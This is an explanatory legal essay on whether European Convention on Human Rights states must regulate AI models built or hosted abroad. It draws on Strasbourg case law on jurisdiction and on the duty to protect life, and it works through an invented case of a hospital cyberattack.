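# Territorial limits of European human rights duties when hazardous AI is built in another country

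## What must a state do about dangerous activities, and why does their location matter?

The European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention) is a 1950 treaty in which European states promise to secure certain basic rights, including the right to life. It belongs to the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, so it binds the United Kingdom, Norway and Turkey as well as France and Germany. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Court) hears complaints against these Convention states, and its Grand Chamber of 17 judges decides the most important ones. Since the late 1990s, the Court has interpreted the right to life to include a duty on states to regulate activities that could kill people.

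That duty developed through cases about waste tips, shipyards, reservoirs and building sites, which all stay in one place, but a company can train an artificial intelligence (AI) model in one country, run it on servers in another and sell access to it almost anywhere. Most of the largest developers are in the United States and China, which the Convention does not bind. If such a model contributes to deaths, it is unclear which state owed the victims a duty to regulate it. As of November 2026, no known judgment of the Court answers that question for AI, so lawyers have to argue from cases about other dangers.

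### How a state comes to answer for a private company

People can bring complaints to the European Court of Human Rights only against states, not against companies. Under Article 1 of the Convention, states "shall secure to everyone within their jurisdiction" the Convention rights. The *Guide on Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a digest of case law by the Court's Registry that does not bind the judges, explains that the Court cannot hold a state responsible for what happened to a person unless that person was within that state's jurisdiction. This relation between a state and a person, called Article 1 jurisdiction, normally exists when the events took place on the state's territory, and exceptions need special justification.

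An early draft of the treaty promised the rights to everyone "residing in" the states' territories. Government experts replaced the phrase, and their recorded reason was that it seemed to leave out people who were inside a state's borders but not resident there. The new wording passed without further discussion.

A state that has jurisdiction is liable only if it has also done something wrong, and a private firm's conduct is not normally attributed to the state. Stoyanova (2023), in *Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights*, sets out the usual grounds on which international law attributes conduct to a state: a state organ commits it, or a private body acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Registering a business or paying tax does not make a developer an arm of the state, so a death to which its product contributes is not ordinarily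 a killing by the state.

The law can still hold a state responsible for its own inaction. A positive obligation is a duty to act to protect people, including from private parties, and it can arise even where the harm itself can't be attributed to the state. The Council of Europe's guidance page on AI, *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, applies this reasoning to AI systems and concludes that states may have to assess the risks such systems pose to human rights and take measures against them. The cases it cites on this point are older and concern other subjects, so its conclusion is a prediction of what the Court would hold.

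### A rubbish tip and a shipyard

Article 2 of the Convention begins: "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." The leading judgment on what this means for dangerous activities is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). Since the early 1970s, several districts of Istanbul had dumped household waste on a slope at Ümraniye. The nearest built-up area was then about 3.5 kilometres away, but over the years people built unauthorised homes beside the tip. In May 1991, experts appointed by a local court reported that no wall or fence separated the refuse from dwellings 50 metres away, and that nothing was in place to stop the methane in the rotting waste from exploding.

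The councils concerned received the report within weeks. The Prime Minister's Environment Office urged them to act on it, and in August 1992 the mayor of Ümraniye asked a court to close the tip. Istanbul City Council opposed him. Dumping was due to stop on 15 May 1993, but on 28 April the methane exploded and the refuse slid over some ten homes. Thirty-nine people died, including nine close relatives of Mr Öneryıldız, who brought the case.

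The Grand Chamber held that the Article 2 duty to protect life applies to any activity, public or private, in which life may be at stake, and all the more to industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. It was not persuaded by Turkey's argument that such a wide reading could turn merely living near an airport or a munitions factory into a violation. The court considers how likely the harm was and who caused it when deciding whether the state did enough.

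Turkey had not done enough. It had safety regulations, but the tip had opened and operated in breach of technical standards, and there was no coherent system of supervision to ensure that this was corrected. Officials also knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to the people living there, so they were obliged to take practical steps on the spot. The Court gave the example of a gas-extraction system, which would not have strained the state's resources. It found a separate breach in the aftermath because a criminal court had given two mayors suspended fines worth about €9.70 for negligence in office and had not addressed responsibility for the deaths.

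The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Brincat and Others v. Malta* (2014) concerned a danger that built up over decades. Workers at the state-owned Malta Drydocks broke open asbestos insulation to repair ships, releasing fibres into the air they breathed. One of them, Mr Attard, left the yard in 1974 and died in 2006, aged sixty-one, of a cancer linked to asbestos. Malta argued that the dangers had gained international prominence only in the late 1970s and that it had legislated in 1987.

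The Court put the date of knowledge earlier, in the early 1970s at the latest. The workers had listed hundreds of publications, many from British medical journals, and Maltese medical training closely followed the British. The judges thought it inconceivable that the country's highest medical authorities had no access to any of this, particularly as one of them had a legal duty to keep up with such developments. The 1987 regulations did not mention asbestos, and nobody appears to have enforced them at the yard. The Court found a breach of Article 2 towards Mr Attard's family and, for the surviving workers, a breach of Article 8, the right to respect for private and family life.

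The reasoning about knowledge applies to AI more easily than much else in these cases. A government that employs people to follow research on AI risks would struggle to claim that it did not know about a danger foreign scientists had described in published work.

Both sites, however, belonged to public bodies, and in *Öneryıldız* the Court stressed that the authorities had themselves set up the tip and authorised its operation. The two judgments are therefore imperfect precedents for a private developer. Stoyanova nonetheless considers ownership irrelevant to whether the duty exists, and *Cevrioğlu v. Turkey* (2016) supports her view. In that case, a boy died after falling into a water-filled hole outside a private building under construction, and the Court faulted the state for failing to inspect.

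In *Cevrioğlu*, the Court accepted that the missing inspections might not count as a cause of the death under the rules of civil liability, but held that proper inspection would have made it more likely that someone found and fixed the hazard. The Court usually asks whether the state failed to take reasonably available measures that had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, although its wording varies from case to case. As Stoyanova explains, a family need not prove that the victim would have lived if the state had acted. This matters when criminals misuse an AI model, because nobody could show with certainty that better rules would have stopped them.

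### What the rules must cover

The regulatory duty, then, is the positive obligation under Article 2 to have and apply rules suited to a dangerous activity. *Öneryıldız* lists what those rules must govern, and *Brincat* repeats the list:

- licensing, so that nobody starts without permission
- the setting up of the activity
- its operation, including practical measures to protect people whose lives it might endanger
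- its security
- supervision, with procedures for finding technical faults and the errors of those in charge

The public must also have access to information about the risk. In *Brincat* the Court said that the state may sometimes have to provide that information without being asked. But the Court remarked in *Öneryıldız* that even a full warning to the residents would not have excused the state, because it had done nothing practical about the gas.

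When a dangerous activity kills people, the authorities must open an independent investigation on their own initiative. The investigation must be able to establish what went wrong in the regulatory system and lead to criminal penalties if the findings justify them.

In difficult social and technical fields, the Court gives states a wide margin of appreciation, meaning latitude in how they meet these duties, and it will not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. A state that fails to apply one measure provided for in its own law may still fulfil the duty through another. The Court expects more where the danger is man-made than where it is natural, and more where someone could have reduced it. It is unclear whether the Court would class an AI model as dangerous by nature, like the waste tip, but it may not have to decide, because the duty covers any activity in which life may be at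 stake.

### From a site to a model

At Ümraniye, an official could measure the 50 metres between the waste and the nearest house, although Turkish regulations called for an uninhabited buffer zone 1,000 metres wide. Experts could enter the site on a local court's order, and officials could close it by turning away the lorries. The people in danger lived next to it, where the council could have warned them. A fixed site usually also has a single permit authority, but this one had several quarrelling councils and ministries, and the Court criticised their lack of coordination. They all belonged to one state, however, and the Court's guide explains that under the Convention a state answers as a whole for events anywhere on its territory, whichever of its authorities was at fault. Two states that disagree over an AI model have no shared authority above them that answers for both.

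The life of a model has stages, and each of them can take place in a different country.

- Training comes first. Large numbers of specialised chips adjust billions of numerical values, the model's weights, until the model performs well. This happens in data centres, which have an address, an owner and a heavy demand for electricity.
- The developer then stores the weights. They are a set of files, and someone who steals them can carry them across a border or send them over a network.
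- Under hosted access, customers use the model over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider can refuse a request, keep records or close an account.
- In an open-weight release the developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The developer cannot call the copies back.
- Use happens wherever the user is, and its effects may appear somewhere else again.

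Training most resembles the rubbish tip at Ümraniye, because an inspector could enter the building where it happens. If the provider hosts the model, it can still cut off access, however far away the users are. Once the model's weights are published, nobody can. No population lives beside the hazard at any of these stages the way the families at Ümraniye did. The people at risk are those who depend on whatever system somebody attacks or mismanages with the model's help.

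In the Istanbul and Malta cases, the hazard and the victims were on the same state's territory. With AI, they may be in different states. The host state is where a company develops, stores or runs the model, and where its building and engineers are. The affected state is where people suffer harm or face the risk of it.

### Who owes a duty, who may legislate and who may enforce

"Jurisdiction" has meanings in international law other than the one in Article 1. It can mean a state's power to make rules, which can cover some conduct abroad, such as that of its own nationals. It can also mean the power to enforce those rules, which stops at the border unless the other state consents. France may legislate for certain acts of a foreign company, but French inspectors may not enter a data centre in California on their own authority. Neither power determines whether France owes Convention rights to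 a given person. A patient in a French hospital is within France's Article 1 jurisdiction even when French inspectors have no power to inspect the source of the danger.

Sources disagree about how closely these ideas are connected. According to the guide, "jurisdiction" in Article 1 must reflect the word's meaning in public international law. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, whose argument Stoyanova discusses, objects that the two concepts serve different purposes. Limits on the power to make rules keep states from infringing one another's sovereignty, whereas Article 1 identifies the people to whom a state owes rights. If Article 1 depended on those limits, a state that acted abroad without lawful authority would escape scrutiny because it lacked that authority.

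Stoyanova grants that this has merit but resists a complete separation. She argues that a court cannot sensibly blame a state for failing to regulate unless the state had the competence to regulate and some means of enforcement, and that international law often permits a state to legislate for conduct abroad without requiring it to. She also argues, on democratic grounds, that the protection a state must provide depends partly on its society's choices about which risks to run and what to spend on avoiding them, and people abroad have no part in those choices. Her argument applies most strongly to claims by foreigners against a host state and less to claims by victims against the state they live in, although the limits on enforcement remain.

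Two decisions from 1983 show how strictly territory can determine which state is responsible. A woman from Northern Ireland, whose husband had been murdered in the Republic of Ireland and whose brother had been murdered in Northern Ireland, complained that both the United Kingdom and Ireland had failed to protect them. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints before they could reach the Court, assigned each death to the state where it had happened. She argued that Britain had not done enough against terrorism in general, but this did not bring her husband within British jurisdiction. The Commission also asked whether any action by the British authorities had played a part in his murder. She had alleged none, so the Commission did not have to decide what would follow if one had. A claim against a state that licensed a dangerous AI model would raise that question.

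The Convention also binds only the states that are party to it. Russia ceased to be a party on 16 September 2022, and the United States and China never joined. Nobody can bring the United States or China before the Court over an AI model, however lax their rules are. A complaint must name a state bound by the Convention and identify that state's own failure.

### An invented case

Suppose criminals use an AI model to plan and carry out an attack on hospital computer systems in Lyon. The systems fail and patients die. Variants of this hypothetical case change where the model comes from and where people die.

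| Variant | The model | The deaths | Position under the Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Built and hosted in California | Lyon | France is the affected state; the host state is not a party |
| B | Built and hosted in Paris | Lisbon and Nairobi | France is the host state; Portugal is a party, Kenya is not |
| C | Weights published from France or from China; the attackers run their own copy | Lyon | France is the affected state, and also the host state if the developer published from there |

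In variant A, the patients are clearly within French jurisdiction, but it is unclear how much France can do about a company in California. In variant B, French officials could inspect the developer in Paris, but the people who died were never on French soil. The families in Lisbon could complain that Portugal had failed to protect its hospitals. The families in Nairobi have no other Convention state to turn to. Unless an exception to the territorial rule covers their relatives, the Court would reject their complaint against France without examining whether France had regulated the developer at all.

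## When is a person within a state's jurisdiction under the Convention?

In the invented case, the families in Nairobi would have to show that their relatives were within French jurisdiction even though they died in Kenya. The Court has accepted jurisdiction over people abroad many times, mostly where soldiers, police officers or other officials were acting there. It has built up these exceptions case by case, so a lawyer with an AI case has to work out which facts mattered in disputes about bombings, arrests and shipwrecks.

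### The territorial rule

The European Court of Human Rights regards the ordinary meaning of "within their jurisdiction" as essentially territorial, and its guide on Article 1 bases the territorial rule on that meaning. A state's territory is the area inside its land and sea borders. A stretch of sea where Italy coordinates rescues, for example, is not Italian territory.

The Court presumes that a state has jurisdiction over everyone inside its borders. *N.D. and N.T. v. Spain* (2020) concerned two men who tried to cross the three fences around Melilla, a Spanish enclave on the North African coast. They had reached the top of the innermost fence when Spanish forces helped them down and handed them over to Morocco. Spain still had jurisdiction over them, because jurisdiction begins at the border, even if the state builds a fence further inside its territory.

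Moving to a Convention state after the event does not bring a person's complaint within that state's jurisdiction. Nor does the gravity of the harm, as the Court held in *Abdul Wahab Khan v. the United Kingdom* (2014). On that reasoning, the scale of an AI disaster that killed thousands of people in Kenya would not bring it within French jurisdiction.

The Court requires proof of jurisdiction beyond reasonable doubt, although it may draw inferences from the evidence. Most exceptions to the territorial rule depend on a state's control over foreign territory or its power over a particular person.

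### The bombing of Belgrade

In April 1999, NATO aircraft bombed the headquarters of Serbian radio and television in Belgrade. A survivor and relatives of the dead complained against Belgium and other NATO members that were parties to the Convention. Yugoslavia, where the bombs fell, was not a party. The applicants argued that anyone who suffers the effects of a state's act comes within that state's jurisdiction, wherever the act or its effects occur.

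The Grand Chamber rejected this argument in *Banković and Others v. Belgium and Others* (2001). It described the Convention as a regional treaty that operates mainly within the legal area of its member states and was not designed to apply throughout the world, even to the conduct of those states. The bombing therefore created no jurisdictional link between the NATO states and the people in the building.

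The applicants also argued, more modestly, that a state with limited control over events abroad should have to secure only the rights that matched its control. The Court rejected this too, because at the time it held that a state owed the Article 1 duty in full or not at all.

### Control over foreign territory

One exception applies when a state has effective control over an area of another country as a result of military action, lawful or not. The state may exercise that control through its own forces or through a local administration that depends on it. Turkey's control of northern Cyprus is the standard example. To assess control, the Court looks first at how many soldiers the state has in the area, and then at how much influence the state gains from its military, economic and political support for the local administration.

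A state with effective control of an area outside its territory must secure all the Convention rights for the people there. It is also responsible for what the local administration does, even without proof that it directed each decision.

In every case where the Court has found this kind of control, the state gained it by military action. In *S.S. and Others v. Italy* (2025), the Court considered whether providing money and equipment could be enough to establish control. A boat carrying migrants was sinking off Libya, and the rescue centre in Rome asked nearby ships to help. A Libyan vessel arrived first and took some survivors back to Libya. The applicants pointed out that Italy had warships in the area and gave the Libyan authorities money and technical assistance. The Court found that this support did not make those authorities so dependent on Italy that Italy controlled the sea off their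 coast.

*Al-Skeini and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2011) concerned six Iraqis who died in Basra in 2003, during the British military occupation. British soldiers shot three of them. A fourth died when a British patrol exchanged fire with unidentified gunmen, a fifth drowned after soldiers forced him into a river, and the sixth died in a British military base with 93 wounds on his body. The Court decided the case on a ground other than the occupation.

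The evidence suggested that British forces were far from controlling south-eastern Iraq, and the Court found it unnecessary to decide whether they did. It held that the United Kingdom had jurisdiction over the people who died in its soldiers' security operations because it had taken on some of the powers of a government there, in particular responsibility for security. A state can also exercise public powers abroad with the local government's consent or at its invitation, and the Court may then hold it responsible for how it uses them.

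Since *Al-Skeini*, the Court has accepted that rights can be "divided and tailored" to the situation, which reverses one part of *Banković*. For example, soldiers who detain a man abroad must not torture him, but detaining him does not oblige their government to provide him with an education. The Court has also found jurisdiction over individuals in places far outside the Convention's legal area, including Kenya and Iraq.

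The core of *Banković* is still good law. Jurisdiction remains primarily territorial, and a person does not come within it merely because a state's actions affect them. The regional limit also survives in part, as the European Court of Human Rights' guide records no case up to August 2025 in which a state had jurisdiction through effective control over an area outside the territory of the Council of Europe's members.

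### Power over a person

A state can also have jurisdiction over someone abroad through "state agent authority and control", even if it doesn't control the surrounding territory. The clearest example is arrest. In *Medvedyev and Others v. France* (2010), the French navy intercepted a Cambodian-registered cargo ship off the Cape Verde islands on suspicion of drug trafficking and confined the crew to their quarters under military guard until the ship reached Brest. The crew were within France's jurisdiction because France had full and exclusive control of them and the ship throughout.

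The Court also limited the exception in the same judgment. It explained that a momentary act abroad is not enough, because Article 1 does not allow a "cause and effect" notion of jurisdiction, under which the applicants in *Banković* would have won.

Shootings are harder to fit into this scheme because they are momentary. In 1996, Turkish or Turkish Cypriot forces fired on a crowd in the United Nations buffer zone in Cyprus. One bullet hit a woman standing outside the zone, on land that Turkey did not control. Nobody had detained or approached her, but in *Andreou v. Turkey* (2008) the Court found that she was within Turkey's jurisdiction because the gunfire had caused her injuries.

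The Court explained its reasoning more fully in *Carter v. Russia* (2021). Two Russians acting for their country's security service had poisoned Alexander Litvinenko, a Russian agent who had defected, with radioactive polonium-210 in London. The Court found that they had exercised physical power and control over his life "in a situation of proximate targeting". The killing was the result of a complex, premeditated plan, and Litvinenko was not an accidental victim and could not have swallowed the polonium by mistake.

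The Court also reasoned that targeted violations of this kind by one Convention state on another's territory undermine the Convention itself. It had already said in *Issa and Others v. Turkey* (2004) that a state may not commit violations abroad that it could not commit at home.

A state can have jurisdiction over a person abroad without using force. In *Veronica Ciobanu v. the Republic of Moldova* (2021), the Court held that a Moldovan boy who drowned at a summer camp on the Romanian coast had been within Moldova's jurisdiction. A Moldovan ministry had organised the trip and put three of its own officials in charge of the children, and no Romanian official appears to have helped look after them. The case shows that a state can have such jurisdiction even when the complaint is that it failed to protect someone. However, Moldova's officials had taken personal charge of the boy, which is much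 more than having the power to regulate something that might harm him.

### Wars in Georgia, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine

These rules are hardest to apply in war, because armies kill people whom they have neither captured nor singled out. In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), the Grand Chamber held that Russia had no jurisdiction over people harmed by its bombing and shelling during the active fighting in the five-day war of August 2008. It reasoned that neither side controls an area while enemy forces are fighting over it "in a context of chaos", and that the same chaos ruled out state agent authority and control over individuals. The Court distinguished shelling from isolated and specific acts that involve proximity, such as soldiers taking aim at someone.

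Article 15 allows a state to suspend, or derogate from, some Convention rights in wartime, but states had not done so when they fought international wars abroad. The European Court of Human Rights inferred that they did not think the Convention applied to that fighting, which supported its own view of jurisdiction. In 2023, the Court applied the same approach to four days of shelling between Armenia and Azerbaijan in 2016 and found that neither state had jurisdiction over the people affected.

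Commentators objected strongly to the doctrine. JURIST's *Dismantling the Chaos Exception* (2025) reports scholars' concern that it would shield battlefield violence from review when people most needed protection. Khachatryan (2025), in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, considers the criticism justified and describes how governments split when the issue returned to the Court. Belgium, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Spain argued that strategically planned firepower across a border is itself a form of authority and control over people. France and the United Kingdom wanted to limit jurisdiction to territorial control or physical custody. The British government warned that a wider rule would open battlefield decisions to unlimited review.

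The Court had already begun to narrow its position in a 2022 decision in the Ukrainian case. It noted that even in the Georgian war it had found jurisdiction over the treatment of detained civilians and prisoners of war. *Georgia v. Russia (II)* was therefore not authority for excluding a whole phase of a war from Article 1.

In its final judgment of 9 July 2025, the Grand Chamber held unanimously that Russia had exercised authority and control over people affected by its military attacks across Ukraine, according to a press release from the European Court of Human Rights (2025). The Court confined the earlier ruling to its facts. It reached a different result because Russia had prepared for a long time and planned its attacks as part of a strategy, pursued since 2014, to destroy Ukraine as an independent state. The Court described such attacks as "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos".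 It reasoned that Russia, by planning and carrying them out to take and keep Ukrainian territory, had assumed a degree of responsibility for the people they affected.

Khachatryan concludes that launching and directing sustained, organised attacks is now enough to bring the victims within a state's jurisdiction. This may be too broad, because in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) the European Court of Human Rights relied on Russia's intention to seize territory as well as on its planning. It is unclear whether the Court would also find jurisdiction over the victims of a long, carefully planned bombing campaign with no territorial aim. The judgment is clearer on the law of war. The judges use it to interpret Convention rights, but it never displaces those rights entirely.

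On 18 June 2026, the Court returned to the 2016 fighting in *V.T. and Others v. Azerbaijan*. According to SUD.UA's *The state is responsible for the actions of its servicemen* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the judgment, attackers ambushed a truck carrying a major in the army of the unrecognised Nagorno-Karabakh Republic on 2 April 2016. He was badly wounded and could not walk, but lived for between thirty minutes and two hours. The Court found that Azerbaijani soldiers had captured, tortured and killed him.

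Neither Armenia nor Azerbaijan had effective control over the area that day, but the Court found that Azerbaijani soldiers had authority and control over the wounded major. This brought him within Azerbaijan's jurisdiction, and the Court held Azerbaijan responsible for breaching Article 2 and the prohibition of torture in Article 3. By contrast, villagers under artillery fire in the same four-day war had been outside the jurisdiction of both states.

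### Decisions taken at home

In the cases closest to AI regulation, officials made or failed to make a decision in their own country, and someone in another country suffered the consequences. None of these cases involved violence by the state.

A national decision does not bring people abroad within the state's jurisdiction merely because it affects them. The Grand Chamber stated this rule in *M.N. and Others v. Belgium* (2020), in terms that would cover many regulatory decisions. Four Syrians had applied for visas at the Belgian embassy in Beirut, saying that they risked ill-treatment in Syria, and Belgium refused. The Court held that they were not within Belgium's jurisdiction. They had chosen to go to the embassy and could leave whenever they liked, so the diplomats never had control over them. It made no difference whether the diplomats or officials in Belgium had taken the decision.

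In *H.F. and Others v. France* (2022), French parents complained that France had refused to bring home their daughters and grandchildren, whom Kurdish-led authorities were holding in camps in Syria. The Court found that the women and children were not within France's jurisdiction for the complaint about conditions in the camps. Neither the women's French nationality nor France's refusal to repatriate them created jurisdiction. Although the local authorities wanted foreign governments to take their citizens back, France would still have had to negotiate with those authorities and organise an operation in Syria. The Court dealt separately with the right of nationals to enter their own country, which a different provision protects.

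If France's refusal to rescue its citizens from the camps did not create jurisdiction over their treatment, a failure to regulate a company whose product harms Kenyans seems even less likely to create it. However, France did not create the danger in the camps, whereas the danger from an AI model developed in Paris would come from French territory. The European Court of Human Rights' guide does not treat this difference as a separate ground of jurisdiction, and in *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), a climate case, the Court refused to base jurisdiction on a state's control over a person's "interests".

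The newest Grand Chamber ruling also favours a narrow approach. On 24 November 2026, the European Court of Human Rights decided three cases about people who had tried to enter Poland, Latvia and Lithuania from Belarus in 2021 and 2022. The Court's press release on the judgments, *Responding to realities of instrumentalisation of migration at Belarus border* (2026), explains that Belarus had tried to destabilise its neighbours by encouraging, helping or forcing migrants to cross.

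In *A.R. and Others v. Poland*, Polish border guards stopped a group of Afghans from crossing at unauthorised points. According to *A Passive Trap* (Zaruchas, 2026), the majority regarded the guards' conduct as merely passive and non-coercive, and therefore limited the reach of jurisdiction beyond the border. Four judges dissented. But the Court unanimously found that Poland had violated Article 3 by removing one applicant to Belarus on 20 October 2021, while an interim order from the Court was in force. A state can violate the Convention only in respect of people within its jurisdiction, so the Court evidently distinguished removing this man from blocking the group's way.

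Heri (2026), in *On Instrumentalizing Migration*, notes that the Court also repeated that states may restrict entry or close their borders completely. Duties to people on the other side of the border would have limited that freedom. The guards in *A.R.* were at least public officials who stood facing the applicants, whereas a ministry that does nothing about an AI company has no contact with the people the company's product may harm.

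### Are the tests consistent?

JURIST and Khachatryan criticize the Georgian judgment, but the difficulty extends to the rest of the case law. The Court has held that an air strike on a building in Belgrade and shelling in Georgia and Nagorno-Karabakh did not create jurisdiction, but that a bullet fired across a line in Cyprus and shelling in Ukraine did. The Court says that cause and effect is not the test, yet it is hard to see what else connected Turkey to the woman in *Andreou*.

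Some of these results can be reconciled. The Court tends to find jurisdiction where a state's agents seize someone or take charge of them, and where they kill at close range or as part of a deliberate plan. It has described its decisions on intentional killing by state agents as a special line of cases under Article 2. But the bombing of Belgrade was also deliberate and planned. If the aim of conquest sets Ukraine apart, then a government that bombs a city in order to annex it owes the inhabitants human rights duties, but may owe them none if it only wants to destroy the city.

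The Court has given practical reasons for declining to find jurisdiction. In the Georgian case, it cited the large number of alleged victims and disputed incidents, the mass of evidence and the difficulty of establishing what had happened. It also noted that other rules, mainly the law of armed conflict, governed most of those events. The judges acknowledged that victims might find the outcome unsatisfactory, but said that governments should provide the legal basis if they wanted the Court to assess acts of war abroad. In the rescue case against Italy, the Court feared that a finding of jurisdiction could discourage states from answering distress calls.

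Its other reasons are that the Convention does not require member states to impose its standards on states that have not joined, and that international law limits what a state may do abroad, out of respect for other states' sovereignty.

The practical reasons carry less weight for AI. A court examining how France licensed a developer would have a French ministry's file and would not need to reconstruct events on a battlefield. The concern about where the duty would stop carries more weight. People in almost any country may use a model or depend on systems that someone attacks with it, so if effects alone created jurisdiction, a state with one large developer could owe Convention duties to much of the world's population.

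### A private AI developer

Suppose the developer in Paris is an ordinary private company and its model helped the attackers who caused the deaths in Nairobi. The patients died outside French territory, so their families need an exception to the rule that jurisdiction is normally territorial.

France does not have effective control over any area of Kenya. It has no troops in Nairobi, and no local administration there survives because of French support. Kenyan hospitals might come to depend heavily on a French model, but commercial dependence is further from military control than Italy's support for the Libyan authorities, which was not enough. France is also not exercising any of the Kenyan government's powers. If Kenya agreed to let French officials run a public service there, such as emergency dispatch, and they used a model to do it, France might be responsible for their decisions, whoever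 had built the model, because they would be exercising public power in Kenya.

State agent authority and control does not establish jurisdiction here because the company's engineers are not agents of France, and neither they nor any French official had power over the patients. The Court will sometimes treat a private employee as acting for the state. In *Mansouri v. Italy* (2025), the captain of an Italian cruise ship carried out an order refusing a Tunisian man entry to Italy and took him back to Tunis. Italian law had given the captain public authority for this task, so the Court attributed his actions to Italy. A developer might be in a similar position if the state had delegated public powers to it, but selling access to a model is ordinary commerce.

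Attribution alone would not establish jurisdiction. The cruise ship passenger was within Italy's jurisdiction because the ship flew the Italian flag and the events began in Italian waters. The patients in Nairobi have no such connection with France. A failure by France to impose safety rules on the developer looks more like the visa decision in *M.N.*, which was made in one country and affected people in another.

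The downing of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, which killed all 298 people on board, offers a comparison for the supply of dangerous technology. According to the European Court of Human Rights' summary of the arguments, the Dutch government said that Russia had supplied a missile launcher which, when used without the rest of its system, identified all aircraft as hostile except Russian military ones. It also said that Russia had not closed its nearby airspace, warned Ukraine or arranged for air traffic controllers to help the crew. A complaint about an AI system released without safeguards could rest on similar arguments.

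But the missile was fired and the aircraft came down in separatist territory that the Court had already found to be within Russia's jurisdiction. The case is therefore not authority that a state acquires jurisdiction over victims abroad simply by supplying the weapon, still less by allowing a private company to supply it.

The position changes if a state's own agents use a model to kill. If a French intelligence service targeted a man in Nairobi and used an AI system to find him and guide a drone to him, his family could rely on *Carter*. The killing would be premeditated and aimed at him, and the use of AI should not change the result, just as the use of polonium did not in *Carter*. The claim would not fail because Kenya is not a Convention state, since the Court has found this kind of jurisdiction outside the Convention's legal area before. A private company that carried out the killing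 on the state's instructions would also be acting for the state under the ordinary rules of attribution.

Even the limits of this exception are unsettled. Litvinenko's killers travelled to London to poison him, and the Court stressed their proximity and that he was not an accidental victim. It has not decided how close an agent must be if software selects the target and the operator is in another country. A claim over the death of a bystander whom the system mistook for the target would also be harder to bring than one over the death of the intended target. If the service used the model to disable a hospital's computers, the family's case would be harder still, because the attacks in the Ukrainian judgment involved physical force and formed part of a campaign to take territory.

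## Must a state protect people on its territory from a model built abroad?

The patients in Lyon, unlike those in Nairobi, were on French territory, so their families do not need an exception to the territorial rule. But a death in Lyon does not by itself put France in breach of the Convention. The families would have to identify something France should have done but did not do, and the Court has said much less about what a state must do when the source of the danger is outside its control.

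### People at home and a danger from elsewhere

The clearest authority is a climate case, *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of older Swiss women and four individual women complained that their government was doing too little about global warming, which made heatwaves more dangerous for them. Part of the complaint concerned what the applicants called "embedded emissions", the greenhouse gases released abroad in making goods for Swiss consumers. By one estimate, imports accounted for about 70% of Switzerland's total greenhouse gas footprint in 2015.

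Switzerland replied that it had no jurisdiction over emissions abroad. It argued that its authorities did not directly control the sources and that the Court had always refused to base jurisdiction on cause and effect. The Grand Chamber saw no real issue of jurisdiction, because the applicants lived in Switzerland and Switzerland therefore had to answer for any infringement of their rights attributable to it. The Grand Chamber treated Switzerland's responsibility for the effects of foreign emissions on them as a separate question, to be examined with the merits. The guide on Article 1 by the Registry of the European Court of Human Rights also describes jurisdiction and responsibility as "very different questions".

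The same reasoning covers the patients in Lyon. The Belgian visa case and the case about the French families in Syria both concerned people outside the state's territory, so France could not rely on them to deny that Article 1 protects people in a French hospital. Whether Article 1 applies depends on where the patients were, regardless of the model's location.

The Court found a breach of Article 8 because of gaps in Swiss domestic law. Switzerland had aimed to cut emissions by 20% from their 1990 level by 2020 but managed about 11%. Its legislation set no targets for 2025 to 2030, and it had never calculated how much carbon the country could still emit. Those failures were enough to decide the case, and the Court did not rule on how much Switzerland had to do about embedded emissions. The judgment is therefore good authority that a foreign source does not take residents outside their state's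 jurisdiction, but it is no authority on what the state must do about that source.

### A small share of a large danger

Switzerland also argued that one country could do little about a global problem. The Court answered that each state's share of responsibility depends on its own capabilities, not on what other states do or fail to do. A state may not excuse itself by pointing to others, whether or not they are parties to the Convention. So France could not defend itself by saying that the United States should have regulated the developer.

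The Supreme Court of the Netherlands had already reasoned this way in the *Urgenda* case in 2019, relying on Articles 2 and 8 of the Convention. It upheld an order that the Dutch state cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020, although Dutch emissions were a small part of the world's total.

Climate change may be too unusual to support a general rule. The Court said it would be wrong to apply its older environmental case law directly to climate change, and that it was developing an approach suited to the subject. It also took the idea of national shares from the United Nations climate treaties, which the states concerned had accepted. No comparable treaty divides the work of making AI safe among states.

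But the European Court of Human Rights gave a second reason, which applies beyond climate cases. When several states contribute to one violation, each state's responsibility under international law depends on its own conduct and its own obligations. Nine months later the Court cited that passage in *Case of Petrović and Others v. Croatia* (2025), which concerned missing babies.

Switzerland emitted greenhouse gases itself, and Swiss shoppers created demand for goods made abroad, whereas France may have contributed nothing to a model built in California except the fees that French customers pay to use it. But the duty to protect life has never depended on whether the state helped create the danger. The Court has said that authorities must pass on information about an imminent threat to health whether people or nature caused it.

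### When the state cannot reach the source

The European Court of Human Rights has dealt most fully with states that lack control of part of their territory in a group of cases about Transdniestria, a strip of eastern Moldova that separatists have run, with Russian support, since a war in 1991 and 1992. In *Ilaşcu and Others v. Moldova and Russia* (2004), four men complained of their imprisonment there after a trial before an unrecognised court. The separatists released Mr Ilaşcu in May 2001, and the Court found no evidence that Moldova had taken effective steps for the other three after that. It held that Moldova had been in breach of the Convention towards those three since that month, even though Moldova had no means of freeing them.

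Moldova had a duty to take the "diplomatic, economic, judicial or other measures" that were in its power and lawful under international law. The European Court of Human Rights repeated this formula in a later Transdniestrian case and added that its task is to check whether the government's measures were appropriate and sufficient, not to choose them.

Moldova met that standard in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Catan and Others v. the Republic of Moldova and Russia* (2012). The separatists had evicted schools that taught in the Latin alphabet. Moldova could not recover the buildings, but it paid for other premises, equipment, salaries and transport so that the children could continue their education. The Court found only Russia in breach.

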